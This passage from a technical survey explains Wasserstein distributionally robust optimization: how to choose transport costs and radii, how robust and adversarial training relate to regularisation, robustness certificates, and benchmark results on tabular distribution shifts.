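Their experiments include predicting whether Californians earn more than \$50,000, with 2,000 people for training and 2,000 for evaluation. They compare a small network trained in three ways. Besides ordinary training, they use adversarial training, which perturbs the inputs, and "tilted" training, which puts more weight on examples with high loss. The threshold is a cross-entropy loss of 3.0. Both robust methods score markedly higher than ordinary training. Adversarial training does best when movement is penalized less than reweighting, and tilted training does best in the opposite case. The same pattern appears for public health insurance in California and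 for deaths among 6,882 COVID-19 patients in Brazil. Protection against one kind of shift therefore does not fully carry over to the other.

They also let only one input feature change at a time, with a 40% error rate as the threshold. On the income task, a logistic regression and a network (both 82% to 83% accurate) are notably sensitive to the feature that indicates whether a person is American Indian. The network is 82% accurate overall but 72% accurate for the racial group on which it performs worst. Adversarial training that perturbs only the American Indian feature improves the worst group's accuracy more than perturbing all the racial features does. Logistic regression is less sensitive than the network on income but more sensitive on health insurance, where it is also less accurate (67% against 71%), so a simpler model is not always more stable.

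The group result is the most useful evidence because a separate measurement confirmed the weakness that the score indicated. The comparison of training methods is closer to a check that the measure works as intended, since each method does best against the kind of shift it was designed for. The income and insurance tests use only California data, so they don't show whether a high score predicts good performance in another state. An analyst must still judge whether a shift of size $S(\tau)$ is plausible, but this is often easier than choosing $\delta$ in advance, because the analyst can look at the damaging shift and consider whether anything like it could happen.

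### Radii that shrink with evidence

A fixed radius is awkward for an agent that learns as it acts, since it should be more cautious on its first day than after a month. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, a paper from August 2026, tie the radius to the agent's current uncertainty. The environment has a hidden type, such as calm or stormy wind, and the agent holds a belief $b$ that gives each type a probability. The baseline is the average of the types' transition laws, weighted by $b$, and the radius is

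$$\delta(b) = \beta H(b), \qquad H(b) = -\sum_z b(z) \log b(z).$$

The entropy $H(b)$ is highest when all types are equally likely and zero when the agent is certain. With two types, it is 0.69 at even odds, 0.20 at 95% confidence and 0.06 at 99%. The constant $\beta$ converts entropy into transport cost. Ganguly and Křetínský limit $\beta$ so that at least one action stays viable under complete ignorance, but the designer has to choose $\beta$ within that limit.

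A transport ball is used because a confident agent may give some disaster a probability of zero. In one example, raising the loss from such a disaster from 50 to 1,000 does not change the KL-based risk but raises the transport-based risk by 807.5.

In their illustration, the radius shrinks from 1.04 to 0.20 as the belief sharpens. They also compute how much value an agent loses by being cautious in a five-state corridor where a hidden storm can make it slip. The gap between the cautious agent's value and that of an oracle that knows whether there is a storm is 8.4 at even odds, 4.4 when the agent is 95% sure of calm, and zero when it is certain.

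Another example shows that a changing radius need not change behaviour. An agent can sprint across a bridge, which earns 100 if the bridge is benign and loses 1,000 if it is not, or crawl across safely for a net 80. Sprinting also loses 1 for the step. If $b$ is the probability that the bridge is benign, sprinting has an expected value of $1100b - 1001$. The robust calculation subtracts the same penalty, $1100\,\beta H(b)$, from both options, as long as neither reaches its worst possible value. The agent therefore switches to sprinting at $b = 1081/1100 \approx 0.983$ for any $\beta$, including the $\beta = 0$ of an ordinary planner.

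Simulation results are consistent with this. In 4,000 episodes of a drone crossing a canyon in uncertain wind, the adaptive planner is about as safe as one that always plans for the worst case, and it earns a higher return. But Ganguly and Křetínský report that it performs much like a standard Bayesian planner, which maximises expected value under its beliefs. They expect a larger benefit when the beliefs are miscalibrated or the environment shifts, but the simulations do not test either case.

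That is also where the rule is weakest. Entropy measures uncertainty among the types on the agent's list, so an agent that is confident and wrong has a radius near zero just when it needs protection. A type missing from the list adds nothing to the entropy. The rule suits uncertainty that shrinks with observation, as $W_p(P_N, P)$ does with more data. An agent that may also face a new kind of environment needs a radius such as $\delta_0 + \beta H(b)$, where $\delta_0$ comes from outside evidence and does not shrink as the agent becomes more confident.

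## Choosing the cost for inputs and labels

A radius can't be interpreted until the analyst has chosen a ground cost. Doubling both the cost of every move and the radius leaves the transport ball unchanged, so only the relative costs of moves matter. The analyst should assign low costs to changes that could easily happen and high costs to changes that he or she considers unlikely.

Suppose the hospital tests its model on four scans and the model reads all of them correctly. Each scan has a limit for added noise and a limit for added patient tilt, and the model misreads the scan only if one of these limits is exceeded. One buyer has older scanners but positions patients the same way, so the analyst sets the cost at 1 per unit of noise and 4 per unit of tilt. Another buyer has identical scanners but less experienced staff, so the analyst sets the cost at 4 per unit of noise and 1 per unit of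 tilt.

| Scan | Extra noise that causes an error | Extra tilt that causes an error | Cheapest error, older scanners | Cheapest error, new staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Both buyers have the same data, model and radius of 0.75, so the opponent can change the four scans by a total transport cost of at most 3. For the buyer with older scanners, that is enough to add noise to scans 1 and 2, and the worst-case error rate is 50%. For the buyer with new staff, it is only enough to tilt scan 3, and the worst-case error rate is 25%.

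### Norms and powers

The usual starting point, which Kuhn and colleagues use in their 2019 tutorial, is a norm raised to a power, so moving from $x$ to $x'$ costs $\lVert x - x' \rVert^p$. The norm determines how changes in several features add up. Suppose a model's score is the sum of 100 pixel values and the input moves a distance of 0.1. The score can change by at most 0.1 if distance is the sum of the absolute changes, by at most 1 under the Euclidean norm, and by at most 10 under the maximum norm, which counts only the largest change and so allows all 100 pixels to shift by 0.1. The maximum norm therefore suits changes that affect a whole image, such as a different brightness setting, while the sum of absolute changes suits damage to a few pixels.

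The power $p$ determines how heavily long moves count relative to short ones. With a Wasserstein radius of 0.1, every point can move by 0.1 whatever $p$ is. If only 1% of the probability moves, it can go a distance of 10 when $p = 1$ but only 1 when $p = 2$, and this distance falls towards 0.1 as $p$ grows. A low power allows for rare, large errors, such as those from a broken scanner, while a high power suits small changes that affect all the data. The power must also be high enough to match how fast the loss grows with distance, or the worst-case expected loss can be infinite.

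Any norm depends on the units of the features. Recording age in months instead of years makes the same change in age 12 times as large. Analysts usually standardise the features by dividing each by its standard deviation, but this also involves an assumption about how the data will shift. If a feature barely varies in the training data, standardising makes even a small change in it count as a large one.

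### Weights on features

A Mahalanobis cost replaces the equal treatment of features with a matrix $\Lambda$ of prices:

$$d_\Lambda(x, x')^2 = (x - x')^{\top} \Lambda\, (x - x').$$

The matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so no move has a negative cost. The name comes from a 1936 paper by Mahalanobis on a distance that accounts for correlations between features. According to *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data* (2013), researchers who learn distances from data now use the name for any distance of this quadratic form.

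The diagonal entries of $\Lambda$ set the cost of changing one feature alone, and the off-diagonal entries adjust the cost when features change together. Suppose standardised height and weight have a correlation of 0.9, and $\Lambda$ is the inverse of their covariance matrix. Raising both by one unit then has a cost of about 1.05, while raising one and lowering the other by one unit has a cost of 20. The ordinary squared distance is 2 in both cases. An analyst who uses this cost assumes that tall people will still tend to be heavy in the new data.

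For the insurer with two lines of business, the unequal weights that Blanchet and Murthy suggest make the length of a change $(x_1, x_2)$ in the two reserves $\sqrt{x_1^2 + \alpha x_2^2}$ instead of the Euclidean length. With $\alpha > 1$, changes in the second line cost more, which suits a modeller who trusts that line's model. If $\beta$ is again the fraction of one line's reserve that the insurer can transfer to the other, the enlarged ruin region is where

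$$\beta x_1 + x_2 \le \sqrt{\frac{\beta^2 + 1/\alpha}{\lambda^*}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_1 + \beta x_2 \le \sqrt{\frac{1 + \beta^2/\alpha}{\lambda^*}}.$$

When $\alpha = 1$, the two thresholds are equal. If the insurer cannot transfer anything ($\beta = 0$) and $\alpha = 4$, the second line's threshold is half the first's. The value of $\lambda^*$ also depends on $\alpha$, because the weight changes how quickly the opponent uses up the budget. Blanchet and Murthy do not determine which weights suit real ruin problems.

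### Changing the label

In prediction, each data point is a pair $(x, y)$ of an input and a label, so the analyst must also price a change of label. A common choice is to forbid it:

$$c\big((x, y), (x', y')\big) = \begin{cases} \lVert x - x' \rVert^2 & \text{if } y = y', \\ \infty & \text{if } y \ne y'. \end{cases}$$

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give two reasons for fixing the labels. Doing so often simplifies the mathematics, and it expresses trust in the mechanism that generates the label given the input.

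If labels are held fixed, a scan keeps its label when it moves. Moving a healthy patient's scan to where the diseased scans lie therefore changes the relation between input and label there. Holding labels fixed is reasonable when the moves would leave the true label unchanged, such as when they add scanner noise.

An infinite label cost also fixes the share of each label. Suppose a model misses 20% of diseased patients and raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy ones. Its error rate is 6.5% at a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease and 9.5% at one where 30% do, even if each group's scans have the same distribution at both hospitals. With an infinite label cost, a ball centered on the first hospital's distribution doesn't contain the second's, however large the radius.

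A finite label cost allows for label noise. If changing a label costs $\kappa$, a budget of $\delta$ can change at most a fraction $\delta/\kappa$ of the labels. The opponent can turn a correct prediction into an error by moving the input or changing the label, whichever costs less. In the example with four scans, a label cost of 1 lets the opponent change three labels, and the worst-case error rate is 75% for both buyers. The costs of noise and tilt no longer matter, because causing an error by moving an input costs at least 1. The analyst therefore has to set $\kappa$ in proportion to the distances between inputs, and a rough estimate of how often radiologists mislabel scans is a better guide than a round number.

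When the label is a number, the analyst can treat it as one more coordinate. *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025) does this for linear regression, with a Mahalanobis distance on the pair $(x, y)$. Changing the label then has a finite cost, which can depend on how the inputs change at the same time.

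### Costs that are not metrics

Blanchet and Murthy's theorem allows asymmetric costs. An analyst who expects scanners to wear out more often than they improve could therefore set the cost at 1 per unit of noise added and 10 per unit removed. For the two hospitals from the first section, moving the first hospital's distribution onto the second's still costs 0.6, but moving the second's onto the first's costs 6. Because the order of the two distributions now matters, the baseline has to come first.

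Squared distance violates the triangle inequality, since moving from 0 to 2 costs 4 in one step but only 2 in two steps of length 1. With such a cost, the analyst can't simply add a radius for sampling error to a radius for real change. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) uses a weak triangle inequality, under which a direct move costs at most a fixed multiple of a detour. For squared distance the multiple is 2, so a radius of twice the sum of the two transport costs is always enough to cover both. The paper calls the transport cost a "Wasserstein distance" for any such ground cost, although the term traditionally applies only to powers of a metric.

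### Learning the cost from data

Setting prices by hand is practical for two lines of business but not for fifty features. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, learn the matrix $\Lambda$ from labelled examples:

1. Standardise the features and find each training example's nearest neighbours. If two neighbours have the same label, put the pair in a set $\mathcal{M}$ of pairs that should be close. If their labels differ, put it in a set $\mathcal{N}$ of pairs that should be far apart.
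2. Choose $\Lambda$ to minimise the total squared distance within the pairs in $\mathcal{M}$, while keeping the total for $\mathcal{N}$ at 1 or more:

$$\min_{\Lambda}\ \sum_{(x, x') \in \mathcal{M}} d_\Lambda(x, x')^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{(x, x') \in \mathcal{N}} d_\Lambda(x, x')^2 \ge 1.$$

3. Use $d_\Lambda^2$ as the cost of moving an input and make changing a label infinitely expensive.
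4. Fit the model that minimises the worst-case loss over the resulting transport ball, choosing the radius by cross-validation.

Suppose the hospital's model uses two features, the brightness of a scan and the width of a lesion. The squared differences in $\mathcal{M}$ add up to 1 for each feature. In $\mathcal{N}$ they add up to 8 for brightness and 4 for width, because the hospital scans its sickest patients on a portable machine that produces brighter images. With nonnegative weights $a$ for brightness and $b$ for width, the problem is to minimise $a + b$ subject to $8a + 4b \ge 1$. The solution is $a = 1/8$ and $b = 0$, so changing the brightness adds to the transport cost but changing the width does not.

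A weight of zero on lesion width lets the adversary change lesion widths without limit. The same problem can arise when $\Lambda$ is a full matrix. The objective and the single constraint are both linear in $\Lambda$, so some solution always puts all the weight on one direction and none on the others. A usable cost therefore needs at least a small weight on every direction.

The aim is to make the opponent use its budget on changes that matter less for the label. If the label depends only on the first of two features, Blanchet and colleagues expect the method to assign a high cost to moving the first and a low cost to moving the second. The fitted model should then rely less on the second feature. They also learn a cost after adding quadratic terms to the features, which helps when the data lie on a curved surface, where two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface.

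They test both versions with a linear classifier on six public data sets, randomly splitting each into training and test data 200 times. The table gives average test error rates, calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Data set | Features | Training examples | Logistic regression | With L1 penalty | Learned cost | Learned cost, quadratic terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 40 | 23.8% | 7.1% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
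| Banknotes | 4 | 20 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 8.1% | 6.9% |
| QSAR (chemicals) | 30 | 80 | 29.9% | 35.4% | 26.7% | 26.4% |
| MAGIC (telescope) | 10 | 30 | 33.2% | 33.5% | 27.3% | 27.0% |
| MiniBooNE (particles) | 20 | 30 | 32.2% | 28.3% | 28.6% | 28.4% |
| Spam | 56 | 150 | 21.1% | 18.9% | 11.3% | 11.1% |

The learned cost clearly beats the L1 penalty, a standard way of shrinking a model's coefficients, on four data sets and roughly ties with it on the other two. Its average test loss, which also reflects how confident the predictions are, is lower on all six.

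The comparison leaves out a robust classifier with an unweighted squared distance. Some of the improvement could therefore come from using a squared Euclidean type of cost rather than from learning its weights. The training sets are also very small, and protection against sampling error should help most when data are scarce.

Nearest neighbours can put pairs in the wrong set, for example when a label is wrong. *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) addresses this by learning the cost through robust optimisation. According to *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021), the analyst assumes that a share $\alpha$ of the pairs is in the wrong set and chooses the cost to allow for that error.

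### Costs from losses, earlier models and causes

Blanchet and colleagues learn the cost before they fit the model, whereas Ohnemus and colleagues use the loss to adjust the cost. They start with an initial distance, resample the data many times, and set the ball's radius so that a chosen share of the resampled data sets, such as 90%, falls inside it. They then fit the robust decision, calculate how a small change in the matrix that defines the distance would affect the worst-case loss, adjust the matrix to lower that loss, and repeat. They add a penalty whenever too few resampled data sets remain in the ball.

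This method assigns high transport costs to harmful shifts, so it needs the penalty to avoid understating the risk. In simulated portfolio problems, Ohnemus and colleagues find that without the penalty, the ball can shrink until it excludes the true distribution. With the penalty, the ball still contains the true distribution with high probability, and both the worst-case loss and the loss under the true distribution fall on average. The gains are larger for smaller samples. However, they have not proved that resampling achieves the intended coverage.

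Wang and colleagues build knowledge from outside the training set into the cost. Suppose a hospital has few patients but can use a linear model with coefficients $\theta$ that someone else fitted to a large population. Their cost is infinite for any change to a label or to the earlier model's prediction $\theta^\top x$. If that model adds two features together, one can rise only if the other falls by the same amount.

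A softer version assigns a finite cost to changing the earlier model's prediction, so the hospital can express partial trust in that model. The strict version can also combine several earlier models, but if there are as many independent models as features, no input can move. As the radius grows, the strict cost pulls the new model towards a multiple of the earlier one, whereas an ordinary cost pulls it towards zero.

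Causal knowledge can restrict the shifts further. In *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) assume that each feature is a known function of its causes plus independent noise. In their example, education equals $\alpha$ times age plus noise, with both features standardised.

Let $\alpha = 1$, and let the cost be the total change in the two noise terms. Age has no cause, so its noise term is age itself. Raising age and education together by one unit costs 1, because education rises with age on its own. Raising age alone costs 2, because the noise in education must fall to cancel the effect of age. The ordinary sum of absolute changes gives the opposite ranking, with 2 for raising both and 1 for raising age alone.

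Ehyaei and colleagues also restrict the couplings to plans that move each noise term separately, so that the terms stay independent. An earlier method preserves only the causal graph, which records which features affect which. For a loss equal to the squared difference between age and education, the worst case under the graph-only method is 5.5% higher than under theirs at a radius of 0.1 and 29.6% higher at 0.4. For the sum of age and education, the gap is about 1% at 0.4, so the value of the extra knowledge depends on the loss.

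The noise terms are independent, so if each is a single number, the radius needed to cover the true distribution shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the number of features. If the analyst has to estimate the causal equations, a relaxed version of the distance converges to its true value as the estimates improve. But a country where age affects education differently lies outside the ball at any radius. The method also assumes that no hidden factor affects both features.

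*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025) uses a causal cost for fairness that assigns zero cost to changing a sensitive attribute and a positive cost to changing the other causes. In the worst case, each person therefore has the attribute value that produces the highest loss, along with its effects on their other features.

### Shifts that the training data lack

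A cost learned from training data can reflect only the variation in those data. If every training scan has the same resolution, for example, resolution adds nothing to either sum in Blanchet and colleagues' learning problem, so the data cannot determine how much a change in resolution should cost.

The method does worse on the hospital's brightness feature. Brightness varies in the training data and predicts disease there, so the method assigns a high transport cost to changing it. If a buyer scans every patient on a portable machine, the model will raise many false alarms, but the worst case includes almost no change in brightness. The learned cost reflects how strongly a feature separates the labels, which can be very different from how likely the feature is to shift.

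The experiments do not address this objection. Blanchet and colleagues split each data set at random, and Ohnemus and colleagues train and evaluate on data from the same distribution. The coverage penalty relies on resampled training data, so it cannot detect a new kind of shift. Allowing for misplaced pairs does not help either, because the pairs that would reveal the shift are missing.

The objection is weak for sampling error, because new data then come from the same distribution as the training data and the error rates above suggest that a learned cost can help. When the distribution itself changes, the best reply is that the pairs can come from another source. Blanchet and colleagues use nearest neighbours only because nobody has supplied the pairs, and they recommend choosing pairs to suit the task.

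Suppose the hospital scans some patients on both machines and adds these pairs to $\mathcal{M}$. Each lesion has the same width in both scans but a different brightness, so the total for brightness in $\mathcal{M}$ rises from 1 to 9. The problem is now to minimise $9a + b$ subject to $8a + 4b \ge 1$, and the solution switches to $a = 0$ and $b = 1/4$. Adding a small constant keeps $a$ above zero. Changes in brightness then add little to the transport cost, and the worst case now includes the buyer's portable machine.

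Earlier models and causal equations can also supply outside knowledge, but they can mislead if they do not hold in the new setting. The paired scans help set the transport costs only for changes that the new machine causes.

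## Training against the worst case

The earlier sections computed the worst expected loss of a model that someone had already fitted. Distributionally robust training chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to make that worst case as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{T_c(Q, P_N) \le \delta} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\theta],$$

where $P_N$ is the empirical distribution of the training data and $\ell_\theta$ is the loss of the model with parameters $\theta$. For some linear models the supremum has a closed form, and the problem turns out to be a kind of regression that statisticians already used. Deep neural networks generally have no such formula, so training has to search for damaging changes one example at a time.

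### Penalties on the coefficients

Regularisation adds a penalty on large coefficients to the training loss, which discourages a model from fitting noise. In their paper on profile inference, Blanchet and colleagues show that several common penalties equal the extra loss an opponent can cause within a transport ball.

Take linear regression, which predicts a number $y$ by $\beta^\top x$, with squared loss. Moving an input from $x$ to $x'$ costs $\lVert x - x' \rVert^2$, and changing a label costs infinity. Let $r_i = y_i - \beta^\top x_i$ be the residual of example $i$. Let $\lVert \beta \rVert_*$ be the dual norm of $\beta$, which is the largest change in the prediction that a move of length 1 can cause. A move of length $t$ then increases the size of the residual by at most $\lVert \beta \rVert_*\, t$, and a move in the right direction achieves this. In the one-variable dual, example $i$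 contributes

$$\sup_{t \ge 0} \left\{ \left(|r_i| + \lVert \beta \rVert_*\, t\right)^2 - \lambda t^2 \right\} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda - \lVert \beta \rVert_*^2}\, r_i^2$$

when $\lambda > \lVert \beta \rVert_*^2$. Lower values of $\lambda$ give an infinite bound. Averaging over the examples leaves one function of $\lambda$ to minimise:

$$\lambda\delta + \frac{\lambda}{\lambda - \lVert \beta \rVert_*^2}\, \mathrm{MSE},$$

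where MSE is the mean squared error on the training data. The minimum is at $\lambda^* = \lVert \beta \rVert_*^2 + \lVert \beta \rVert_* \sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}/\delta}$, and substituting it gives

$$\sup_{T_c(Q, P_N) \le \delta} \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[(Y - \beta^\top X)^2\right] = \left( \sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}} + \sqrt{\delta}\, \lVert \beta \rVert_* \right)^2.$$

The earlier example in which the expected loss rose from 0.50 to 0.72 is the case $\lVert \beta \rVert_* = 1$, $\mathrm{MSE} = 0.50$ and $\delta = 0.02$.

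The robust model therefore minimises $\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}} + \sqrt{\delta}\,\lVert \beta \rVert_*$. If the ground cost uses the Euclidean norm, the penalty is the Euclidean length of $\beta$. If it uses the maximum norm, the penalty is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the method is the square-root lasso, which often sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

Suppose two models predict how many days a patient will stay in hospital. One uses a single feature with a coefficient of 2 and has a root mean squared error of 3.0 days. The other uses four features with coefficients of 1 and has an error of 2.9 days. Let $\sqrt{\delta} = 0.1$. Under the Euclidean norm both penalties are 0.2, so the second model has the lower penalized error, 3.1 against 3.2. Under the maximum norm the penalties are 0.2 and 0.4, so the first model has the lower penalized error, 3.2 against 3.3. The maximum norm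 lets all four features shift at once, which raises the penalty on the model that relies on all of them.

A second example shows how the radius affects the fit. A single feature and the noise each have variance 1, and the true slope is 1. The sample is large enough to ignore sampling error, so ordinary regression finds the true slope and has a mean squared error of 1.

| Wasserstein radius $\sqrt{\delta}$ | Robust slope | Robust model, baseline error | Robust model, worst case | Ordinary model, worst case |
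|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 1.33 | 1.87 | 2.25 |
| 0.71 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.91 |

At a radius of 0.5, robust training raises the error on the baseline by 33% and cuts the worst-case error by 17%. At radii of about 0.71 and above, the robust model does not use the feature at all.

An analyst who already chooses a square-root lasso penalty by cross-validation can use this result to interpret the penalty as a radius, and then set that radius with the profile function. The result does not give the analyst a new family of models.

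### Lipschitz losses

Logistic regression, a standard classifier for labels $y = \pm 1$, has the loss $\log(1 + e^{-y\beta^\top x})$. With plain distance as the ground cost and labels again fixed, Blanchet and colleagues prove that

$$\sup_{T_c(Q, P_N) \le \delta} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\beta] = \mathbb{E}_{P_N}[\ell_\beta] + \delta\, \lVert \beta \rVert_*.$$

The same formula holds for the hinge loss of support vector machines. The right side is the Lipschitz bound, because neither loss can rise faster than $\lVert \beta \rVert_*$ per unit of distance. For logistic loss, the opponent approaches the bound by moving a tiny share of the probability far into the region where the model is confident and wrong. The equality therefore requires unbounded inputs. If the inputs are bounded, the formula is still an upper bound but may be too high.

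Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, give general versions of these penalties, building on lemmas by Gao. For a $W_1$ ball, the Lipschitz bound is exact if the loss is convex in the data. For a $W_2$ ball of radius $r$ and a smooth loss, the worst case exceeds the average loss by approximately

$$r \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\!\left[\lVert \nabla_z \ell(z) \rVert^2\right]},$$

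with an error of at most $\alpha r^2/2$, where $\alpha$ is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. Robust training with a small radius therefore penalises any model, including a neural network, whose loss changes quickly near the data.

Nietert and colleagues also bound how much the robust model's true loss can exceed the best model's. Suppose the ball of radius $r$ contains the true distribution. The robust model's true loss is then at most its worst-case loss over the ball, which is at most the best model's worst-case loss. Every distribution in the ball is within $2r$ of the true one, so the best model's worst-case loss exceeds its true loss by at most $2rL^*$, where $L^*$ is the Lipschitz constant of the best model's loss. The robust model's excess loss is therefore at most $2rL^*$, regardless of the other candidates' Lipschitz constants.

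### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model fail. Adversarial training generates such inputs during training and fits the model to them. The usual version changes each input by at most a fixed distance. Finding the worst such change is hard in a deep network because the loss can have many local peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at one that isn't the highest.

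Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, fix the penalty $\lambda$ instead of the radius. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training example $z$.
2. Starting from $z$, use gradient ascent to find a point $\hat{z}$ that approximately maximises $\ell_\theta(\hat{z}) - \lambda c(\hat{z}, z)$. Their experiments use 15 ascent steps.
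3. Compute the gradient of $\ell_\theta(\hat{z})$ with respect to the weights $\theta$, holding $\hat{z}$ fixed, and take a step that lowers the loss.

We can hold $\hat{z}$ fixed in the third step because $\hat{z}$ maximizes the objective, so a small change in $\hat{z}$ has no first-order effect on its value.

The second step is easy when $\lambda$ is large. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is $L_{zz}$-Lipschitz, which limits how sharply the loss can curve upwards. With squared Euclidean distance as the ground cost, the penalty adds downward curvature of $2\lambda$. If $2\lambda > L_{zz}$, the objective is strongly concave, so it has a single peak and gradient ascent converges to it quickly. In the squared-loss example, $L_{zz} = 2$, which gives the familiar condition $\lambda > 1$.

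Networks built from ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero, have kinks, so they don't meet the smoothness condition. Sinha and colleagues prove that the inner problem is NP-hard for these networks, so they recommend smooth alternatives. A large $\lambda$ also means a small radius, so their guarantees cover only small to moderate shifts.

Their tests on MNIST digits are now mainly of historical interest. All the training methods had at least 99% accuracy on clean test images. Against imperceptible attacks, the new method matched or beat other forms of adversarial training, but it did worse against large ones. It took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about as long as the other adversarial methods. It also greatly reduced the gradients near the test images, which is consistent with the penalty formula for smooth losses.

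### Certificates

Training in this way also yields an upper bound on the worst expected loss. Let $\phi_\lambda(z)$ be the highest value of the inner objective for example $z$. With high probability, for every $\theta$, $\delta$ and $\lambda$ at once,

$$\sup_{T_c(Q, P) \le \delta} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\theta] \le \lambda\delta + \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_\lambda(z_i) + \epsilon_N.$$

The first two terms come from weak duality, and $\epsilon_N$ accounts for the difference between the training data and the distribution $P$ they were drawn from. The bound is tightest when $\delta$ equals the average transport cost of the perturbations the algorithm found. The first two terms then equal the average loss on the perturbed examples.

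The term $\epsilon_N$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{d/N}$ for a model with $d$ weights. With a million weights and 100,000 examples, that factor is about 3.2 before constants, which makes the bound useless. Sinha and colleagues concede that $\epsilon_N$ may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave it out of their plots. Held-out data give a better bound. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$, and the analyst fixes the model and $\lambda$ before looking at 10,000 test examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error to about $0.012M$ with 95% probability, regardless of the number of weights.

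As with the stability score, the certificate can make a model look safer than it is if gradient ascent misses the true maximum. On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues report strong concavity for only 98% of the training examples, so the bound they plot is not fully proven.

Loss also differs from error rate. When a classifier picks the wrong label, it gives the true one a probability of at most 1/2, so its cross-entropy loss is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A worst-case expected loss of 0.10 therefore guarantees only that the error rate is at most about 14%. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) studies this mismatch between classification error and the losses used in training.

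The certificate covers ordinary adversarial training. If every example moves at a cost of at most $\delta$, the average cost is also at most $\delta$, so the moved data lie in the transport ball. In the squared-loss example with $\delta = 0.02$, each point can move about 0.14, which raises the expected loss to 0.66. The worst case over the transport ball is higher, at 0.72, because the opponent can use the whole budget to move the point at 1.

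*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) addresses robust overfitting, in which a model resists attacks on its training data much better than attacks on new data. It proves one certificate for clean test data and another for test data in which every input can move by up to $\varepsilon$. The second certificate typically requires a larger training budget, $\varepsilon + \sigma$, but the first implies that too large a budget can hurt performance on clean data. *Concave Certificates* (2026) develops a geometric framework for analysing robust risk.

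*Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) uses the same idea for testing. It searches a Wasserstein ball for the distribution that most affects a model whose internals the tester cannot see. According to the paper, a small radius keeps the test data realistic by limiting the shift in each feature. But the radius limits only the average change, so a few records can still change a lot unless the ground cost prevents it.

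### Results on natural shifts

A certificate covers every shift inside the ball, but natural shifts may lie outside it. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 86,000 model configurations on five tabular datasets about income, house moves, health insurance, road accidents and taxi rides. They compared 22 methods, trying 200 settings of each for every pair of populations, and chose the settings using data from the source population.

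They also split each loss of accuracy into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different relation between inputs and labels, by comparing the two populations on inputs that occur in both. The table gives the results for the best version of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

| Shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to a changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
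| House moves, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, younger to older Californians (simulated) | 11.2 | 0% |

In the paper's main analysis of 169 pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, the changed relation accounted for over half the fall in 87% of pairs. The figure in the paper's introduction is 80%.

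The DRO methods did well on the taxi, house-move and simulated income shifts but worse on the other four, and their accuracy varied greatly with their settings. Tree-based methods were competitive in six of the seven cases, but their accuracy fell about as much from source to target as that of other methods. They probably did better on the target because they also fitted the source better.

This is only indirect evidence about transport balls, because the benchmark did not include any. Its DRO methods minimised the loss on the worst-off part of the data, the loss on the worst predefined group, or the worst-case loss over a chi-square ball. They all used a standard neural network, while the methods for imbalanced data and fairness mostly used XGBoost, so some of the differences between methods may come from the underlying model.

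Wang, Liu and colleagues support that suspicion in an expanded version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023, last revised August 2025). Across eight datasets, 172 pairs of distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations, they find that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the way of choosing its settings affect performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

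*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) covers 15 tasks and finds that a model's accuracy on the new population tends to rise linearly with its accuracy on the original one. In Liu and colleagues' data, this relation is much weaker when the labels' dependence on the inputs changes. A straight line explains 84% of the variation in accuracy on the new population for the simulated age shift, but 19% for the move to Puerto Rico.

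### Why robust training can fail

Suppose 60% of people with a certain age, education and job earn more than \$50,000 in California, but only 30% do in Puerto Rico. If a model predicts a high income for the whole group, its error rate is 40% in California and 70% in Puerto Rico. If it predicts a low income, the rates are 60% and 30%. No model that uses only these features can do well in both places.

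With an infinite label cost, no transport ball around the California data contains this change. With a finite label cost, a ball can contain it, but that ball also contains label changes of the same cost in every other group. Nothing in robust training specifies that Puerto Rico differs mainly in some groups, so the training may protect against the wrong changes and lose accuracy everywhere.

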